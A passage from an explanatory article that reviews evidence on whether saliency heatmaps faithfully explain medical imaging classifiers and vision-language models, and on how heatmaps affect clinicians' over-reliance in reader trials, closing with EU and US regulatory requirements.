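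Sigut, Fumero and colleagues found look-alike heatmaps in practice (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023). They trained 20 image classifiers to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. They divided the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, into six sectors and treated everything outside it as background. For each heatmap, they identified the sector with the largest share of the hottest pixels.

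The table gives the percentage of maps in which each sector came first, for the public collection DRISHTI-GS1. "Temporal" means towards the temple and "nasal" means towards the nose.

| Sector | Classifier answered healthy | Classifier answered glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 23.43 | 26.43 |
| Nasal | 23.38 | 22.08 |
| Background | 17.30 | 14.55 |
| Temporal inferior | 11.63 | 12.93 |
| Temporal superior | 10.15 | 10.45 |
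| Nasal inferior | 8.52 | 7.00 |
| Nasal superior | 5.59 | 6.56 |

The sectors rank in the same order whether the answer is glaucoma or healthy. The classifiers behind these maps had balanced accuracies of 79% to 85%, so they could distinguish the two groups fairly well. Averaging over seven heatmap methods and four architectures may have hidden differences between individual maps. In their own collection, Sigut and colleagues did find a difference. The lower temporal sector, which glaucoma tends to damage early, ranked first in 17.2% of maps for glaucoma and 9.5% for healthy eyes.

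Similar heatmaps for healthy and glaucomatous eyes don't mean that a classifier is faulty. Glaucoma thins the rim of the optic disc, so a classifier has to use the rim to recognise either kind of eye. But a doctor can't use the location of the heat to check whether the classifier's answer is right.

### Absent findings

When a model answers "no effusion", there is no lesion for the heatmap to highlight. On an upright film, fluid around the lung usually collects first in the sharp corners between the diaphragm and the chest wall. A sound model would depend on those corners to rule out effusion, and a faithful map might colour them, but a map for "effusion" might colour them too.

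Small findings that can appear anywhere are harder still. Suppose a model estimates for each of 100 lung patches the probability p_i that it contains a nodule, and treats the patches as independent. Then

$$P(\text{no nodule}) = \prod_{i=1}^{100}(1-p_i)$$

In a healthy patient with every p_i at 0.001, the probability of no nodule is about 0.905. Hiding any one patch removes its factor and raises the result to 0.906, so the occlusion map is flat. If one patch instead contains a nodule with p_i = 0.95, the probability of a nodule is 0.955, and hiding that patch lowers it to 0.094, so the map has one bright spot. The model works correctly in both cases, but its map highlights a region only when the answer is yes.

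False denials are a problem in vision-language models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on radiographs from ChestX-ray14. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B denied pneumothorax on all 432 films that had one. Qwen's explanation for one of these films was that the lungs appeared "fully inflated". A heatmap with red along the edges of the lungs, where the air of a pneumothorax often lies, would have made that denial look well founded.

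### Diseases and shortcuts without a single location

For a disease that affects both lungs, such as edema, no single spot is the correct one. A summary of the map's location can then be badly wrong. One such summary is the centre of mass, the average position of the heat, where h_i is the heat at position x_i:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i h_i x_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

If half the heat is 8 centimetres left of the midline and half is 8 centimetres right of it, the centre of mass is on the midline, where there is no heat. The pointing game has a different weakness here, because it would count a hit even if the map showed the disease in only one lung.

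In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) used the centre of mass and acknowledged this problem. They trained seven image classifiers on brain scans from 101 patients with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, and their accuracies didn't differ significantly.

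Schizophrenia's effects on the brain are subtle, widespread and still under investigation, so nobody could outline a correct region. The researchers instead required that at most half of the Grad-CAM heat lie outside the brain. They also required the heat's centre of mass to be consistent within each group and to differ between patients and healthy people. Two classifiers met all the requirements. For each one, the researchers found the 1% of points where heat differed most reliably between the groups. The two sets of points didn't overlap. With a looser threshold, they overlapped mainly at the front right of the brain.

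Jelitzki and colleagues take their heatmaps' agreement with earlier research as support for their approach. However, that research links the disease to frontal, temporal and subcortical regions, which together make up much of the brain. A heatmap with little information about the disease could easily overlap some of them.

A shortcut may not be confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 radiographs. A classifier could detect such a difference anywhere in the image, including the lungs, so a heatmap could reasonably highlight the lungs even if the classifier was using sharpness or contrast instead of signs of disease.

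### Testing a suspicion

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that a map doesn't have to prove anything to be useful, because it can raise a suspicion that researchers then test. DeGrave and colleagues did this well with COVID-19 classifiers. Their first set of COVID-19 films came from scientific publications and websites, and the comparison films came from one American hospital. The heatmaps often highlighted side markers, which differed in style between the two sources. So the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative films, and the classifier's output changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. On films from Spanish hospitals, the classifiers lost half their predictive performance.

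DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), however, caution against requiring explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They recommend rigorous testing on internal and external data as a more direct way to achieve the same goals. But DeGrave and colleagues had already pointed out that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so a classifier that uses them can still do well in external tests.

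Part of the disagreement comes from two different uses of heatmaps. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients, whereas DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to audit classifiers across many films. An auditor can follow up a strange map with an experiment, which is usually not possible for a doctor with one patient and one map.

The schizophrenia study didn't include that experiment. Four of the seven classifiers exceeded the 50% limit on heat outside the brain, which suggests that they relied mainly on something other than brain tissue. Jelitzki and colleagues think such maps might mean that a classifier had memorised the dataset. But they had removed the skull from the scans, and their outline of the brain included a margin to allow for blurring, so most of the area outside it was blank. An area that is equally blank in every scan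 can't help separate patients from healthy people. Either the blank area differed between scans, perhaps in its size or in traces left by processing, or Grad-CAM highlighted areas that had no effect on the output.

To test this suspicion, a researcher could take scans of one patient and one healthy person, both labelled correctly by the classifier, and swap everything outside the brain. If the classifier then labelled each new scan according to the surroundings, the suspicion would be correct. If it labelled them according to the brain, the heatmap would have been a false alarm. Repeating the swap between two patients would show how much the editing itself affects the classifier.

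Heat in an unexpected place can also mark real signs of disease. In the glaucoma study, the background ranked first in 25.8% of maps on the G1020 collection, more often than any sector of the disc. The nerve fibres around the disc may contain real signs of glaucoma, and Sigut and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found useful information outside the disc even when all of it was hidden. But their own classifiers had balanced accuracies of only 50% to 53% on G1020, so whatever they used in those images was of little help.

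A heatmap that highlights nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut, partly because developers can alter a model's heatmaps without altering its predictions. The heatmap also wouldn't look suspicious if the shortcut were inside the expected region. The radiologist in the drain study found the shortcut by reviewing the classifier's mistakes, not by looking at heatmaps.

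Another approach is to identify the visual concepts a model uses rather than the areas. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) did this with a large model that classified chest radiographs as normal or abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, though that depends partly on the definition of "abnormal", since a radiologist would usually report a pacemaker too. These wires often cross the heart and lungs, so a heatmap that highlights them could easily look as if the model were using the heart and lungs themselves.

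## How clinicians respond to heatmaps

A heatmap is useful to a doctor if it helps her accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. It does harm if it leads her to accept wrong answers she would otherwise have rejected. Researchers call this over-reliance.

A doctor's average accuracy with the model doesn't separate these effects. As *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, accuracy can rise because she adopts right advice more often or because she has become better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose the advice on yes-or-no questions is right in a share p of cases, and she agrees with a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice. Her accuracy is

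$$A = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If a heatmap raises a clinician's rate of accepting right advice and her rate of accepting wrong advice by the same amount d, her accuracy changes by d(2p − 1), where p is the share of advice that is right. When 70% of the advice is right, a 5-point rise in both rates raises her accuracy by 2 points, although she is no better at spotting errors. Experiments therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarizes earlier experiments and concludes that explanations tend to raise acceptance of both.

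Wrong AI advice can make radiologists much less accurate even without a heatmap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An explanation that let doctors catch such errors would be very valuable.

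### Heatmaps beside a biased model

The most direct test of whether heatmaps do this ran from April 2022 to January 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI.

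Each clinician then received predictions for six more cases, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
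|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, a clue that something was wrong. Yet they reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the harm in place.

This result weakens the argument that heatmaps can warn clinicians of a problem, at least for busy generalists. None of the participants specialized in reading images. Some may not have recognised that a highlighted area was irrelevant, and others may have noticed but trusted the prediction anyway. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

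### Boxes instead of heatmaps

A second American trial, also in 2022, included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest radiograph cases with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the advice, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Expert radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds of explanation, so the trial did not test a model's heatmaps.

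When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with example images, which was not a statistically significant difference. The boxes probably helped partly by showing physicians where to look. When the advice correctly identified a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook, 64% of physicians who saw a box got the case right, compared with 46% of those who saw an example image.

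The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is roughly how far a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice per second spent considering it. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the measure rises whenever people read faster, and a box may be quicker to read than a second radiograph. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with example images.

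The accuracy figures for wrong advice are therefore better evidence of over-reliance than the trust score. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses in each group were also wrong. The trial had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the boxes increased or reduced over-reliance. Physicians also didn't report different levels of confidence with the two kinds of explanation, so their confidence ratings would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

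### Right or wrong advice, good or poor explanation

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, varied both the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

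The advice came from a real but small vision-language model. Its image network, a DenseNet, classified the radiograph, and a text generator then wrote an explanation for the predicted finding. The heatmaps, on a 7×7 grid, were Grad-CAM maps of the image network, so they concerned the classification, not the text. Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that 70% of the advice was right. They told participants that each condition used a different AI model, to keep opinions about one kind of explanation from affecting the next.

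Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right and rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation can rate well beside wrong advice. For example, a heatmap might highlight a real opacity that the model had mistaken for pneumonia when it was a collapsed part of the lung. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

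| | Explanation in the poorer half | Explanation in the better half |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Revealing: its faults help expose the error | Misleading: it makes the error look well founded |
| Advice is right | Confusing: its faults cast doubt on good advice | Convincing: it supports good advice |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so heatmaps alone made no detectable difference. That average combines two opposite effects. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, apparently compared with advice alone. In the revealing and convincing cases, heatmaps with text beat advice alone by 6.3 points and heatmaps alone by 4.5, which implies that heatmaps alone gained about 1.8 points over advice alone. Kayser and colleagues don't report that gain as significant.

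Taken at face value, these two figures give a rough break-even point. If f is the share of cases in which a good heatmap accompanies right advice or a poor one accompanies wrong advice, the average effect is

$$1.8f - 4.9(1-f)$$

which is positive only when f is above about 73%. Both inputs are imprecise, so the threshold could easily be somewhere else. But a heatmap that matches the correctness of the advice only slightly more often than not would probably do more harm than good.

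When the model was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with written explanations alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants who saw wrong advice with a clinically sound text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than participants who saw no explanation. Adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance, but when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, participants did 5.7 points better with text alone than with the combination. Some effects in the study lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant.

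The result for combined explanations looks promising for systems that already write fluent text, but the heatmaps seem to have helped partly by being visibly wrong. When participants rightly rejected the advice, they rated a heatmap as more useful the less clinically correct it was. Training or masking a model so that its heat always falls on the lungs and heart would remove these visible faults without making the answers more accurate, so doctors would have one less reason to doubt a wrong answer.

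"Good" here also means only plausible, because Kayser and colleagues did not measure whether the highlighted areas had influenced the advice.

### A heatmap before the answer

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants an image classifier's heatmap before its diagnosis, so the heatmap's effect can be examined separately. The participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, looked for injuries and other abnormalities on radiographs of the arm and hand. (Radiographers take the images, and some also report on them.) The classifier was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, far below its performance on its original test images.

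These are the percentages of correct answers at each stage:

| Group and model's diagnosis | No AI | After the heatmap | After the heatmap and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Radiographers, model right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Radiographers, model wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points in all and the radiographers' by 4.3. More than half of each drop, 5.7 and 3.1 points, came after they saw the heatmap but before they saw the model's diagnosis. When the model was right, accuracy rose substantially, but almost all of the gain came from the diagnosis, and the students' accuracy fell slightly after the heatmap.

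The losses when the model was wrong are tentative, because the statistically significant changes were in other groups of cases. In one of those groups, examinations that showed an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, and showing the model's diagnosis as well raised it to 72.4%. Participants may have had trouble interpreting a heatmap without the diagnosis. A bright patch over the wrist could be evidence for "abnormal" or "normal", and a patch in the wrong place could draw attention away from a fracture.

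The study's design makes the size of these effects uncertain. No control group looked at the images a second time without a heatmap, so participants might have changed some answers even without one. Participants judged single images at the first two stages and whole examinations at the last. Each person saw only three examinations, and 43% of them used a phone. Still, students changed their minds after seeing a heatmap in 23.5% of responses, compared with 14.3% for radiographers, which suggests that the least experienced people may need the most protection from bad heatmaps.

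### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians often dislike heatmaps. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation. They also estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate by design. However, written explanations led them to accept wrong advice most often.

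Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about eight kinds of explanation for chest radiographs. On a scale from 1 to 5, heatmaps scored 2.73 for being understandable, below a diagnosis alone (3.24) and a bounding box (3.67). They scored 2.06 for speeding up work, compared with 2.64 for a diagnosis alone. A bounding box combined with a written report scored highest on every question.

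Participants in this survey also made diagnoses, and they made the most false ones when shown heatmaps. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. However, the comparison between methods is weak because participants saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each. A hard radiograph in the heatmap condition could explain the poor result.

Surgeons gave similar ratings for a different task. For *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines nerves, arteries and other structures during operations on the pituitary gland. The surgeons saw one still frame with five kinds of additional information, including a saliency map. The researchers drew these displays by hand as illustrations, so the saliency map did not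 come from a model.

| Display | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| Most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map had the lowest mean score over five questions, though not significantly lower than the similar training images, and it scored higher than they did on the question about satisfaction (3.91 against 3.70). The surgeons did not rank it significantly above the outlines with no explanation. One surgeon objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others noticed that the map emphasised the most obvious structures, while the danger in surgery lies at the borders between them.

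A certainty map looks much like a heatmap but has a more practical purpose, which is to show surgeons where to be careful. That may explain its popularity. It would help only if the model were less certain where its outlines were wrong, and Khan and colleagues did not test whether any of the displays changed surgeons' decisions.

### When a heatmap helps

The experiments are less contradictory than their headline results. A heatmap can improve a decision if it looks worse when the answer is wrong, and if the doctor notices the difference and acts on it. In the trial with biased models, the maps looked worse when the models were wrong, but clinicians did not make enough use of that difference. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants reacted to the quality of the heatmap, so they did worse when it did not match the quality of the advice.

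The most favourable result comes from a setting where both the model and its heatmaps were usually accurate. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The hottest point of the heatmap was on the tumour in 91% of cases, so few heatmaps could have misled the radiologists.

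Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without the heatmaps, because the radiologists had already seen every image once. A second reading is faster and lets them correct mistakes. The study could have measured how much the heatmaps contributed by showing half of the images with heatmaps first, or by including a second reading without them.

Heatmaps can also help radiologists decide when to distrust a model's prediction. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* reports that, for a model that classifies breast tumours on ultrasound, the maps highlighted the inside of the lesion when the classification was correct and captured the important features poorly when it was wrong. The paper advises radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lies beyond the tumour's edge or the map is mostly blue.

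Discarding a model's answer when its heatmap is mostly blue is reasonable if such maps also tend to accompany errors in new patients. Developers should check how many errors this rule catches and how many correct answers it discards, since a faithful map of a very small tumour would also be mostly blue. One senior radiologist's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% when using the whole system, which is little evidence for or against the heatmap rule.

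*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic diagnosis from photographs of faces, found that participants' confidence matched the correctness of the model's predictions slightly better when they saw explanations. After a wrong prediction, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. After a correct prediction, it rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. The standard errors were large, and the effects on accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations, so the difference may be due to chance.

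A vision-language model's heatmap may not be any better when its answer is correct than when it is wrong. A last-token attention map is the same for the answers "yes" and "no", and Sadanandan and Behzadan found almost no relationship between MedGemma's attention and what its answers depended on. Doctors therefore have little reason to trust an answer more because its heatmap looks good.

### No decision trial with current models

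No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how heatmaps from a current medical vision-language model affect clinicians' diagnoses. The closest study, by Kayser and colleagues, used a model far smaller than MedGemma or LLaVA-Med, and the heatmaps came from a conventional image classifier inside that model. It is unknown whether its results apply to attention maps shown beside a long generated report.

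Developers have asked clinicians to rate the maps. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a model that combines chest radiographs with clinical text, one radiologist graded 116 cross-attention heatmaps from 1 (focused on unrelated anatomy or hardware) to 5 (centred on the disease). The paper favours these maps over Grad-CAM, claiming that Grad-CAM doesn't reflect how the model reaches its decision. The radiologist's grades can't support that claim because they measure how plausible the maps look.

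Ratings of this kind largely measure the same thing as overlap scores. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists scored heatmaps from a model that generates radiographs from text. They did not see the boxes that other experts had drawn, but their scores still tended to rise as the heatmaps overlapped more with those boxes (correlations of 0.46 and 0.43). The five clinicians who compared attention maps for Liu and colleagues did not have to decide whether the model's answer was right.

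A generated report contains many statements, and the heatmap may support only one of them, which adds a risk that the older experiments could not measure. *MIRROR* (2026), which presents a system for drafting radiology reports, gives an example from the system's own output. The draft stated that the heart was normal, with a width less than half that of the chest, and that the corners beside the diaphragm were clear, but the system had measured neither. The draft also reported a consolidation, which the overlay marked correctly, and the paper warns that a reader who checks the consolidation will then tend to trust the neighbouring sentences as well. The system's developers have run no reader study, so they have no evidence that the overlay helps anyone.

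A trial could test this by giving clinicians generated reports with some true and some false statements, with or without heatmaps, and recording which statements they corrected. A third group should see heatmaps from other patients, to test whether the heatmap's content matters. If that group trusted the reports as much as the group with the correct heatmaps, clinicians would be reassured by having a heatmap, regardless of what it showed.

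### What regulators ask for

Neither European nor American rules specifically require a heatmap. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it when necessary.

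US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap would not exempt a radiograph model. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published non-binding guiding principles on transparency. The regulators recommend that developers communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available.

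A heatmap could help meet these demands if its developer explained what the colours measure and showed that clinicians interpret the output better with it. An attention map labelled "why the model gave this answer" would be hard to defend on current evidence, and it could work against Article 14 by encouraging over-reliance. The trial with 457 clinicians is the closest test of what Article 14 requires. It measured whether clinicians could resist a wrong output, and the heatmaps did not reliably help them.
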